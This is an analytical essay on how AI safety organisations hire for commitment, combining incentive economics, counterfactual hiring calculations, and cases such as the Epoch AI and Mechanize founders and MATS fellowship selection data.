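Employers can also redesign jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a firm should put the tasks it can measure easily in one job and the remaining tasks in another, even if the two workers are identical. It can then reward the first worker strongly for results without harming the second worker's tasks. A safety laboratory might have an engineer run the standard tests and a researcher look for problems the tests miss. It could hire the engineer for skill alone and ask only the researcher about commitment. This is close to Ellison's practice, though she divided jobs by power rather than measurability. The division hurts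 research if the person who runs the tests is also the one most likely to notice something odd.

Another result is that employers should restrict outside work most when the work inside is hard to measure, because employees on a flat salary can earn more by putting extra effort into outside work that pays commission. A laboratory that pays flat salaries therefore has a reason to worry if its researchers also earn fees from AI start-ups, however committed they are.

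Firms do seem to behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on makers of electronic components, some of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent agents in others. The best predictor of which they used was how hard managers thought it was to measure one person's sales, and firms tended to use their own staff when it was hard. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. These cases show what firms choose, which may not be what works best. They also come from industries where firms can eventually measure their profits, whereas a safety laboratory might never find out that its pay scheme was wrong.

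### What caring adds

Holmstrom and Milgrom say little about why one worker cares more than another, but Besley and Ghatak (2005) centred their theory on this question in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*. They asked how an employer should pay people such as doctors who want to save lives and researchers who want to advance knowledge.

In one economic model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the chance of success equals the worker's effort. The worker receives a bonus for success and may also value success for its own sake. Effort equals the bonus plus the value the worker places on success. If success is worth 0.6 to the employer and the worker cares only about money, the employer's best bonus is 0.3 and the project succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If success is also worth 0.2 to the worker, the best bonus falls to 0.2, but effort rises and the project succeeds 40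 per cent of the time.

Motivation and money competed in the testing example, but they add together in Besley and Ghatak's model because the employer can see whether the project succeeded and pay for success. The model therefore fits safety work with a visible result, such as repairing a known security flaw, better than it fits the search for unknown dangers. It also leaves out the possibility that bonuses weaken motivation. One of Ellison's readers said there was some evidence that payment by results erodes people's interest in intellectual problems without improving their answers. If so, a laboratory that hires committed people and then pays them by results could lose some of that commitment.

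When richer employers want the same people, motivation can save the employer money instead of producing extra effort. Suppose both workers in the example could get another job worth 0.125 to them, after allowing for the effort. To match that offer, the employer has to pay a bonus of 0.5 to the worker who cares only about money, but only 0.3 to the motivated one. Both then supply effort of 0.5. If the outside offer rises to 0.18, the employer only breaks even on the first worker but still gains from the second.

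A non-profit competing with AI companies for staff may get no more work out of committed researchers than a company would get out of anyone it paid enough. But the non-profit may be able to afford only committed researchers.

Besley and Ghatak found some support for this in American hospitals. Studies had shown that for-profit hospitals used performance bonuses significantly more, relative to base salaries, to pay their managers than non-profit hospitals did. As managed care increased competition, non-profit hospitals began to link their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. The model explains both findings. In it, richer rivals force a mission-driven employer to offer bigger bonuses, which accounts for the second. However, both findings predate the model, and other explanations may fit them. A hospital's board can also inspect its finances, so the comparison is more relevant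 to how a safety organisation might have to pay its managers than to how it should judge its researchers.

The theory predicts that, among mission-driven employers with similar outside competition, those that pay the largest bonuses will get the least effort. In the model, a larger bonus always makes a given worker try harder, but the employers whose staff care least about the mission need bonuses most. Someone comparing laboratories might therefore wrongly conclude that bonuses reduce effort.

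### Which mission?

In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers get the full benefit of success only when their employer's mission is the one they favour, so a general wish to do good isn't enough. Two doctors may both want to save lives but disagree about how to treat the sick, and each will work harder in a hospital that treats patients the way they favour.

This counts against using EA as the test. An effective altruist who thinks a laboratory's research programme is useless has little motivation to make it succeed, whatever they believe about the long-run future. Ines, the hospital security specialist, might have plenty without being an effective altruist at all. An employer that wants the extra effort in the model should ask candidates what they think of its own plans. (It will also have to tell whether they mean it. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see exactly what each worker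 cares about.)

An employer can also compromise on its mission. Besley and Ghatak give an example in which an employer and a worker both care about the mission but want somewhat different versions of it, and the best choice lies halfway between the two. The worker then tries harder and needs a smaller bonus. In a laboratory, this might mean letting a researcher spend part of the year on a problem that she thinks is important and her manager doesn't. Many research employers already do something similar, though usually as a perk.

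Close agreement between staff and their organisation makes the organisation harder to change. People who joined because they believed in one way of doing things will resist another. Besley and Ghatak call this conservatism. It could be a serious drawback in AI safety, where a new model can make last year's research programme obsolete. Researchers should be more willing to switch if they are committed to reducing harm rather than to a particular method.

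Some effective altruists have hoped to find committed people by paying less. *Demandingness and Time/Money Tradeoffs are Orthogonal*, a post on the EA Forum, describes their reasoning that frugality is hard to fake, so a frugal movement attracts only very altruistic people, while high salaries attract people who want money. The post argues that this confuses two separate questions. Economic theory suggests a further distinction, between how much an employer pays and what it pays for. A generous flat salary doesn't draw a researcher away from work that nobody can measure, because she receives it either way. It may attract some people who don't care about the mission, but a low salary turns away an unknown number of people who do care and have children to support.

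### When the mission changes

Motivation of this kind depends on the employer keeping to its mission. Besley and Ghatak warn that if a donor makes a gift conditional on changing the mission, staff may lose motivation and the organisation may become less productive. They expect something similar in public agencies when a new government imposes its own policies. A committed employee can also leave if the mission changes.

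Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. According to *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (Kara, 2026), he wrote in his resignation letter that he had recently found it hard to let his values govern his own decisions and the organisation's, especially under outside pressure. He also wrote that the "world is in peril", referring to several crises at once, including AI, bioweapons and divisions in society.

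Kara connects Sharma's resignation with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted the company to loosen its restrictions and allow military use of its models for "all lawful purposes". By then there was talk of blacklisting Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Sharma may have had this in mind, but nothing Kara reports from his letter mentions the Pentagon. She also cites media coverage describing a conflict between the company's declared mission and its commercial priorities. His words, as she quotes them, support a more modest conclusion, that he left after finding it hard to act on his values in that job.

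An employee who cared only about the salary would have had less reason to go. An employer that hires for commitment may therefore find it easier to keep its staff while it sticks to its mission, but may lose them sooner if it doesn't. Kara notes that other AI safety figures had resigned in the preceding months, and she expects companies to have trouble keeping such people if they feel increasingly at odds with their employers. The resignations that make the news are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because people who leave for a better salary seldom publish their reasons, and neither do committed people who stay.

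The harm done by a departure like Sharma's depends partly on who takes over the job. Employers that want to avoid such departures could follow Besley and Ghatak's suggestions of a board of trustees to protect the mission, a leader devoted to it, and perhaps promotion from within. These measures place demands on the employer as well as the staff. Personal loyalty, which Ellison accepted as a substitute for shared values, would be an easier way to keep people, since loyal employees are more likely to stay when the organisation changes direction, including when the new direction is wrong.

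## What a hire changes beyond the job itself

When a laboratory hires one researcher, it turns away others, who then do other work. The researcher it hires will eventually leave too, with knowledge, contacts and a reputation gained there. A firm that only wants to make money can ignore most of these effects, but an employer that wants AI to do less harm has to consider them, because it also cares about harm outside its own laboratory. What rejected candidates do next tends to count against hiring the most altruistic person, while what employees do after they leave tends to count in favour.

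### The candidate who would do good anyway

Effective altruists often tell job-seekers to ask who would get the post if they didn't take it. Dickens (2016), in *Altruistic Organizations Should Consider Counterfactuals When Hiring*, argued that employers should likewise ask what each candidate would do if rejected. Someone who cares a lot about helping others will probably find another useful job, and Dickens counted this as a reason not to hire them. One of his examples was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had hired some analysts who might otherwise have become consultants. Another was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, some of whose researchers might otherwise have worked on relatively unimportant problems in academic mathematics.

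Suppose an AI safety lab has one opening and two candidates. Candidate A is a devoted effective altruist who would do 100 units of good in the job. Candidate B is nearly as skilled but doesn't much care where she works, and would do 90. If the lab rejects A, she will do 80 units of good at another safety organisation. If it rejects B, she will write advertising software and do 10.

| Decision | Good done by A | Good done by B | Total |
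|---|---|---|---|
| Hire A | 100 at the laboratory | 10 elsewhere | 110 |
| Hire B | 80 elsewhere | 90 at the laboratory | 170 |

A would do the job better, but the world gains 60 more units of good if the laboratory hires B. The choice should depend on how much good each candidate adds by joining, which is 20 units for A and 80 for B.

This result would hold even if we were fairly wrong about B, whose work would have to fall from 90 units to 30 before A became the better choice. Motivation matters most where nobody can check the work. A reader of Dickens's post gave the good example of an analyst who doesn't care, and so may keep quiet about a fact that makes three months of her own work irrelevant. A fall from 90 to 30 is easiest to imagine in a job like grantmaking, where an indifferent employee can waste other people's money as well as her own time.

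A mistake about what A would do elsewhere is more likely to change the answer. Hiring B is better only if A would do more than 20 units of good elsewhere. If A will either find the 80-unit job or do nothing useful, her chance of finding it must be above 25 per cent. MATS turns away most of its applicants, so many people who want to work on AI safety don't get to. But someone who came second for a laboratory job has better prospects than most of them.

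A might also take the other job from someone else. Suppose the other safety organisation would otherwise hire C, who would do 70 units there and only 5 anywhere else. Hiring B now yields 90 from B, 80 from A and 5 from C, or 175. Hiring A yields 100 from A, 10 from B and 70 from C, or 180. A becomes the better hire, though nothing about A or B has changed. To compare candidates correctly, an employer would have to work out how each hire would affect who fills other jobs across the whole field, and it's hard to believe that anyone does.

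Candidates also know much more about their alternatives than employers do. If a laboratory became known for marking down devoted candidates, applicants would start saying that they would go into banking if they weren't hired. Dickens expected his argument to change the choice of candidate only very rarely.

The argument is probably most useful for deciding where to look for staff. It counts against hiring people who have other good offers in AI safety, but not against hiring for commitment. Well-connected effective altruists are especially likely to have such offers, because field-builders have spent years introducing them to employers. Ines, the hospital security specialist, has no such connections. If a laboratory rejects her, she will go back to protecting hospitals, which is useful but does little about the danger that worries her most. A committed outsider like her could be a better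 hire than either A or B.

### The same sum at an AI company

Replacement gets more complicated when the employer may be doing harm. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining a company that he thought had a serious chance of causing, or playing a large part in causing, human extinction or the loss of human control. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, mostly on the risks of advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design the specification for the character and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude.

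Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he didn't base his decision on this. As a first approximation, he wrote, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. The employee's own work can outweigh this harm if it does enough good. He believed this was true of several safety researchers he knew at companies he rated well below Anthropic.

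One of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking well of Anthropic was that he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He cautioned that anyone who tries this thought experiment must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, perhaps with some at non-profits or in government. This is Dickens's question applied to a whole company. Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and admitted that he was adding to the problem. He said he was mostly uncertain about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

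A critic replied that Carlsmith had written a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. The critic said he could have worked for an international treaty to restrain all the companies at once. Carlsmith supports that kind of restraint, but thinks somebody also has to learn how to make advanced systems safe, because the purpose of a pause would be to allow time for that work. Much of the disagreement is about the best alternative Carlsmith had to the job, which outsiders can't easily judge. The critic thought he would make an effective lobbyist or diplomat, while Carlsmith thought his skills were especially suited to working on the specification.

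Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, made the replacement argument much more bluntly. Some people in the field think that aligning today's models does more harm than good, because it helps companies release them sooner and the methods won't work on far more capable systems. Halberstadt replied that this is no reason to refuse an alignment job at a leading AI company. Plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, so if a worried researcher declines one, the company will hire somebody just as good who doesn't care about existential risk, and it won't slow down at all. A worried employee can at least steer the research towards methods that might work on stronger systems, and can resign publicly if the company crosses a line. Halberstadt advises people to state that line publicly before they join.

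A reader pointed out that the premise supports the opposite conclusion. If an equally good person will fill the post, worried researchers are free to work at places that need worried people, such as METR, which assesses the dangers of AI models, or the advocacy group Encode. The reader also doubted the premise, because their impression was that alignment posts at top companies sometimes go unfilled or go to noticeably weaker candidates.

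Halberstadt's answer was that equal talent doesn't mean equal work. The replacement will study what matters to the employer, which may be whatever gets the current model out of the door. Halberstadt also narrowed the advice to people who would otherwise work outside AI safety altogether. (Halberstadt's own alternative is an ordinary software job.)

With this restriction, the advice is close to Dickens's. Suppose a worried researcher would do 30 units of good in an alignment post, her replacement would do 20, and the replacement would do nothing useful elsewhere. By joining, she adds 10. She should decline if she could do 25 at METR, and accept if she would otherwise write payroll software. She adds the 10 units only by choosing different research from the replacement, so hiring her would add nothing at a company that gives its alignment staff a fixed list of tasks. Such a company could hire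 a competent engineer with no particular views and leave her for a non-profit to hire, since the non-profit may be unable to attract that engineer anyway.

If somebody else will always take the job, it seems that a worried researcher might as well do capabilities work. Halberstadt raises this awkward consequence of the argument in a footnote but has no clean answer, and falls back on the judgement that capabilities research is obviously bad while alignment research is a borderline case. People tend to remember only one of the two effects of replacement, though it reduces a person's responsibility for harm by exactly as much as it reduces their credit for good.

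A job can also change the person who takes it. Carlsmith expected pressure from confidentiality, from colleagues who share a view of the world, and from money. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI except when writing about his work there. The financial pressure was harder to address. One reader, commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argued that a person who assesses Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if the assessment finds that it is unsafe to continue. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest. He decided to accept shares for now and keep the question open, partly because he could give the money away, and partly because he also valued security, freedom and being able to help his family. Testing a candidate's values at an interview tells an employer little about how holding valuable shares for several years will affect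 that person.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and five colleagues launched Epoch AI in 2022. They announced that it would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch looked for donors and staff on the EA Forum, and by one critic's count received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy. Many effective altruists seem to have assumed that an organisation with these supporters shared their fears about AI.

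On 17 April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced a company called Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they wrote that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", and wanted this to happen as soon as possible. They called the market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

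*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for another month or so. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding capabilities work. Besiroglu's part hurt most because he had co-founded Epoch and been its associate director from the beginning.

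Mechanize now sells its simulated workplaces to leading AI companies. A model attempts a task in one of them, such as finding a bug in a program, and the AI company uses the resulting grade to train the model. So far, Mechanize has focused on software engineering. In May 2026 it released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. iFeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) describes the test and reports that Mechanize had raised $9.1 million the month before, at a valuation of $500 million.

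Google then discussed a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a company of about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Under the proposal, Google would license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed its hiring deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. Within a year and a half of the announcement, Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, had moved from a non-profit that safety donors supported to one of the largest AI developers in the world.

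Google's interest in Mechanize makes it harder to maintain, as some people had, that the alarm was exaggerated because start-ups with enormous ambitions usually fail. But the argument about replacement applies to Mechanize too. Dyos lists other start-ups, including Mercor and Artisan, that were already promising to automate human work, so without Mechanize the AI companies might have bought something similar elsewhere. Any harm its founders did is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if these rivals had been the suppliers.

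Sevilla stayed at Epoch, and his own views came under scrutiny. He wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but did worry about concentration of power and people gradually losing their influence. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He emphasised that he was speaking for himself. Epoch's staff held a range of views, which he thought important for working out what would happen. People who disagreed with him could still use Epoch's research. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid progress, rely heavily on it, though he doesn't share their outlook.

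Sevilla also said that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit from AI, since ten years' delay could matter a great deal to his older relatives. Even if waiting a century cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, he wouldn't personally take the deal, because everyone he knew would probably be dead. He would seriously consider it if the wait cut the risk a hundredfold. (He didn't think this was the choice that anyone really faced.)

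His critics thought he had failed to be impartial. His defenders replied that faster AI would help his relatives only by helping everyone else's too, so he was in effect putting people alive now ahead of future people, as many effective altruists do. How much delay to accept depends heavily on moral theory. A century's delay would deprive nearly everyone now alive of whatever good AI might have done them. A longtermist would consider that loss small compared with a 14-point better chance of a good future. Longtermists and people who count only the living may therefore agree that AI safety is worth working on but disagree about how fast AI should arrive.

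### Whom an employer empowers

After the announcement, one effective altruist argued that employers should ask whether they want a candidate to have more power, because a job makes people more powerful. The writer called it short-sighted to hire whoever does the job best regardless of shared values, as organisations are often inclined to do, because this considers only what happens while the person works there.

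The writer also worried that people at AI companies and safety groups, who talk fairly freely to forecasters, might stop if they thought a forecaster would use what they said to start a company that speeds up AI. Donors who fear extinction would have less reason to fund Epoch, however good its research. Some of the harm from both would fall on the colleagues who stay behind and on other forecasting groups, which had no say in whom Epoch hired.

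The writer conceded that they would be willing to empower somebody diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if that person held opposite views. Shared values matter when those qualities are missing. An employer that accepted this would look first at a candidate's conduct. Ines would do well, because she once reported a flaw that her manager wanted to hide.

But it isn't clear that the founders of Mechanize would have failed such a test. All three had discussed their views at length on podcasts, and Barnett had argued openly against the usual case for AI risk. When people later attacked Mechanize for trying to automate software engineering, Barnett replied that faster AI would bring people alive today better medicine and more wealth sooner, and that he didn't expect any lasting harm large enough to outweigh these gains. His critics think he is badly wrong, and some suspect that the money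 influenced him. But he could be wrong without being dishonest, and nobody seems to have shown that the three broke a promise.

Epoch also didn't need a better screen to find out what they thought, because they were open about it. It hired them knowing, or easily able to know, that they disagreed with its more worried supporters. Perhaps the supporters made the mistake. Forecasts of AI progress are useful both to people who want to speed it up and to people who want to slow it down, so a donor who funds an organisation because its subject is close to AI safety should first find out what its leaders believe. Epoch deserves some blame too, since it looked for money and staff among effective altruists, apparently without warning them that many of its people didn't share their fears. Opinions can also change after a grant arrives, and the money Epoch was raising in February 2023 was meant to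 last until September 2025.

A forecasting organisation also has a good reason not to select staff by their view of AI. One Mechanize founder had said that he expected AGI to be 30 to 40 years away. If Epoch had hired only people who thought AGI was close and dangerous, its forecasts would have tended to reflect that view, and readers would have learned more about Epoch's hiring than about AI. Forecasters who think alike are also likely to make the same mistakes. An Epoch employee warned that the proposed caution was likely to create an intellectual bubble.

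Defenders of caution replied that an employer can separate beliefs about timing from beliefs about danger. A person can expect AGI in forty years and still think it reckless to hurry. Another might put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand and consider that far too high. Epoch could have hired such people and kept a range of forecasts. But it would still have had fewer employees who thought the danger negligible, which is a view forecasters ought to test.

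Another suggestion was to be open-minded about hiring but stricter about promotion, because an excellent researcher can be poor at judging which projects will do harm. Critics doubted that an organisation could pass over a capable person for years without explaining why. Stricter promotion would not have helped at Epoch, because Besiroglu was in charge from the start.

The Mechanize case also makes shared values look like stronger protection than they are. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply, allied billionaires invested, and the company then moved from internal research towards selling models to Amazon and the military. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic has probably done more good than harm, and he may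 be right. But anyone who objects to Mechanize because it speeds up AI has a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose founders would have passed almost any test of concern about AI safety. Marcus Abramovitch, an investor who backed Mechanize, would probably have passed a test of altruism, since he has given large sums to animal welfare. By one account, he helped persuade Mechanize's three founders that a non-profit was the wrong structure for what they wanted to do.

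### Free opinion, agreed limits

One proposal is meant to keep Epoch's range of opinion while preventing another Mechanize. Researchers could believe whatever they liked about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, but they would agree in advance not to do a few things, such as leaving to found a company that speeds up the technology they had been studying. Similarly, journalists disagree about politics but can share a rule against taking bribes from the people they write about.

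The main objection to limits on conduct is that they also select for opinion. A journalist of any party can see what is wrong with a bribe, but somebody who thinks faster AI will save millions of lives would see a promise not to speed it up as a promise not to save them, and might take a different job. If the limit is enforced only by disapproval, it may not stop anyone. Effective altruists already disapproved of founding companies like Mechanize, and its founders went ahead. If the limit is strict enough to stop people, those who disagree with it most won't sign. Contracts that restrict later work have the same problem and are hard to enforce in many places.

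People who want such a limit also need to say what it is for. When a sceptic asked which information the Mechanize founders had misused, the answer was that they were recklessly accelerating AI. That complaint is about what the company does, and it would be just as serious if the founders had never worked at Epoch. The critics also wouldn't welcome some effects of a general rule against using experience from a job in ways the employer dislikes. It would have required silence from several people who left OpenAI because they feared it was careless about safety, and who then warned the public about companies like it.

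A rule against using confidential information for private gain avoids most of these problems. Optimists and pessimists can both follow it, so it wouldn't narrow the range of opinion much, and it would reassure people who talk to forecasters. But it might well not have prevented the founding of Mechanize, since much of what the founders had learned at Epoch was general knowledge about how AI improves. A rule broad enough to cover that knowledge would have kept out people like Barnett.

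Some optimists would accept a broad rule for the sake of an interesting job, so an employer might lose three out of ten rather than all of them. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on the work. A forecasting group needs people who might prove its supporters wrong, but a team that looks for security flaws in AI models can probably manage without anyone who hopes to speed up their development.

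### How much risk is too much

The two-candidate example can include later careers. Suppose B, if hired, has a chance *p* of later using what she learned to do 500 units of harm, while A has none. Hiring B now yields 170 − 500*p* on average. Hiring A still yields 110. A is the better choice when

170 − 500*p* < 110

so *p* must be greater than 60 divided by 500, or 12 per cent. If the laboratory thinks B has a 5 per cent chance of doing the harm, it should hire her anyway.

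Only the risk that the job adds is relevant. If B had a 10 per cent chance of founding a harmful company without working at the laboratory, hiring her would have to raise that chance above 22 per cent before A became the better choice. A could also do harm, despite being devoted. If the job gives A a 5 per cent chance of doing the same damage, perhaps by helping to found a well-meaning company that joins the race, the threshold for B rises from 12 to 17 per cent.

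The size of the harm matters just as much, but the calculation is less useful here. With 5,000 units at stake, the threshold falls to 1.2 per cent, and no interviewer can tell a candidate with a 1 per cent chance from one with a 2 per cent chance. People also disagree about whether the effect is harmful at all. Elmore would count Mechanize as a large harm and Barnett would count it as a large benefit, so an employer using this method first has to decide who is right about AI.

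B may also change for the better. Some effective altruists recommend hiring a mixture of people, because newcomers mostly adopt an organisation's culture if enough of their colleagues believe in it. B might join for the salary and still be working on AI safety twenty years later. A 6 per cent chance that the job leads her to do an extra 500 units of good would add 30 units to the expected value of hiring her, and raise the threshold for hiring A from 12 to 18 per cent.

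Employers can estimate how much power a job gives better than they can estimate a hire's other effects beyond the job. An engineer who maintains testing software may leave with little she couldn't have learned at an ordinary technology firm. An associate director leaves knowing the donors, the researchers and the AI companies' plans, and investors will return his calls. A laboratory could reasonably hire B as the engineer but want to know much more about her before making her associate director.

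## How employers judge commitment, and what the filter costs

Before giving a candidate power, an employer can check her references and her record in training programmes, read her written answers, interview her and test her work. She will usually know what the employer hopes to hear. The employer may never learn what she has already given up for the work, which is the strongest evidence of her commitment.

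Most published interviews on how AI safety employers judge commitment are about operations and management staff. The evidence on researchers is mainly selection data from the MATS fellowship and interviews in which hiring managers talked mostly about skill.

### How researchers get through

Ines, the hospital security specialist, would start at a disadvantage because she knows nobody in the field. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical research. Employers relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's word. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

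A former colleague can reveal a lot about a candidate's commitment. He may have seen whether she dropped a promising result when it turned out to be wrong, or stuck with a dull problem because it mattered. But employers mainly wanted to hear about research taste (a sense of which projects are worth doing), speed, communication and independence, and they suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow covering these qualities.

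MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned working analyses, gives some idea of how much a referee inside the field helps. According to its *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors put 19.6 per cent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation on the shortlists that decided offers, compared with 7.2 per cent of those who didn't. Mentors shortlisted 4.4 per cent of applicants who had a referee from an industry unrelated to AI or research, compared with 9.2 per cent of those who didn't. Ines's referees would mostly be of this kind, and the manager who wanted her to keep quiet about a security flaw may be reluctant to praise her for reporting it.

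People with a referee in AI safety have usually done some safety work already, so the reference may not be what got them shortlisted. Reviewers also seem to learn little from it that they can't find elsewhere. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the previous round. Those with a safety referee later averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' ratings, and the others averaged 7.31. Once the analysis accounted for the reviewers' own scores, including one for motivation, knowing about the referee didn't improve predictions of the mentors' ratings. The sample is small and leaves out everyone MATS rejected.

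Employers like fellowships because they can watch somebody work for months. But some of the people MATS interviewed thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. It may also be too short to tell who is committed, because fellows hoping for a job have little reason to behave badly. And for many applicants, a fellowship is no longer much of a sacrifice. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Ines would give up a steady salary to take a place, but a student might give up a summer and gain an introduction to a rich AI company.

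MATS tells applicants that it wants people who are genuinely committed to reducing the risks from AI, rather than people who want "a general career in AI". In the winter of 2023–24, its mentors tried to measure this by rating each fellow's value alignment out of ten. A five meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. The median rating was eight, and 85 per cent of fellows got at least a six. A sceptic objected that many of the mentors worked at leading AI companies and might not notice careerism in people who were following them there. MATS replied that the company mentors had given lower ratings, averaging 7.3 against 8.0 from the rest. MATS thought those mentors were probably stricter and their fellows probably less committed.

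These ratings may also fail to separate commitment from skill. Mentors in later rounds scored fellows separately for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation across all four scores. Mentors who rate a fellow's research highly tend to rate her mission alignment highly too. Committed people might do better research, but the same pattern would appear if a halo effect led mentors who admired a fellow's research to overrate her commitment.

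### What the form, the interview and the test reveal

The MATS form for summer 2026 asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1 per cent of the top-scoring fifth of applicants and 3.8 per cent of the bottom fifth. It calls the question a cheap and effective screen. The scores predict fairly well whom mentors will choose, though some of that could be circular if the first round of screening used the same answers.

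The ranking is much worse as a test of commitment. An applicant's order of risks is a forecast, and her score depends on whether she agrees with MATS. Ines thinks somebody will use AI to bring down a country's power supply. If the reference order puts AI systems escaping human control first, she loses points for an honest opinion, while an applicant who reads the relevant blogs can guess what to write.

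Applicants also reported on the form which kinds of AI safety courses, programmes and organisations they had been involved with. The number of kinds barely distinguished shortlisted applicants from the rest. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant would score higher on this count than a randomly chosen other applicant about 53 per cent of the time, where chance gives 50. The figure was 60 per cent for years of involvement and 65 per cent for the ranking of risks. The analysis suggests that somebody with one serious project looks the same on this measure as somebody with three superficial ones.

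Researchers who interview applicants may not ask about motives at all. One applicant to an earlier MATS round was invited to interview with twelve mentors and got offers from five. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the mentors mainly asked for research ideas and then how to make them more concrete. Nobody asked why the applicant wanted to work with them. This is one person's account of one round, but it fits the 23 interviews in which employers said they were short of people who could work independently.

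Work tests measure skill, some very directly. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda welcomed applicants of all backgrounds to his 2025 group and asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on a real research problem. Ines could do well here without knowing anyone or using any particular vocabulary. Spending 20 unpaid hours on a test also shows some determination, but it takes spare time, and a parent with a full-time job has less of it. Shorter tests can mislead. Over three rounds, scores on a standard coding test predicted whom MATS admitted but not how mentors later rated them.

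So a researcher could pass every step without producing much evidence of commitment either way, though employers say they want it. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They wanted people who could lead work on their own and who cared deeply about AI risk. Candidates didn't need years in the field, but they had to explain from their own perspective why the work mattered, and ideally their career choices would reflect this.

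Career choices are the better evidence of the two, because anyone can prepare an explanation. Ines's willingness to take a 40 per cent pay cut ought to count for a lot with these managers. (BlueDot adds that employers regard its own free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and what the course teaches is context.)

Public calls for researchers often ask for commitment and knowledge of the field separately. *Applying to MATS* lists strong motivation for a career in AI safety as one criterion and knowledge equal to a BlueDot course as another. In 2024 Anthropic told prospective fellows that it was just as interested in people new to the field, provided they had exceptional technical ability and a genuine "commitment to / interest in" safe and beneficial AI. Commitment and interest are very different requirements, since almost any good machine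 learning student can express interest in AI safety during an interview. A more recent Anthropic advertisement asks for people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks, which states the purpose more clearly but is no easier to check.

### Operations and management staff

The field calls people who run programmes, manage staff and build organisations "generalists". In 2026, a small team published two interview studies about generalists on the EA Forum. The team's members were themselves trying to move into AI safety as generalists. For the first study, they contacted about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply. One of the seven was a second conversation with someone they had already interviewed, and most of the organisations did governance or field-building work. For the second, they did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to get into the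 field and seven with leaders of organisations or people who match candidates to jobs.

Most of the 18 professionals got in touch because of the first study, which had described how hard it was to get into the field, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviews are useful for finding out what employers do and how candidates respond, but not for estimating how common a practice is.

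Personal connections were again the most reliable way into the field. Four of the participants in the first study said so outright, and nearly all the others implied it. But generalists have fewer fellowships to get them noticed, because most select for research skill. Someone who would make an excellent head of operations therefore has trouble entering the programmes where people usually prove their commitment.

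For a while, employers treated a fellowship connected with EA as a credential for generalists, a sign that the person probably had the right values and knew the basics. The first study reports that this credential is losing its meaning as AI safety grows apart from EA, and that nothing adequate has replaced it. That ought to help someone like Ines, who never had the credential, but it could also make things worse for her, because employers who no longer trust a formal signal may ask their friends instead.

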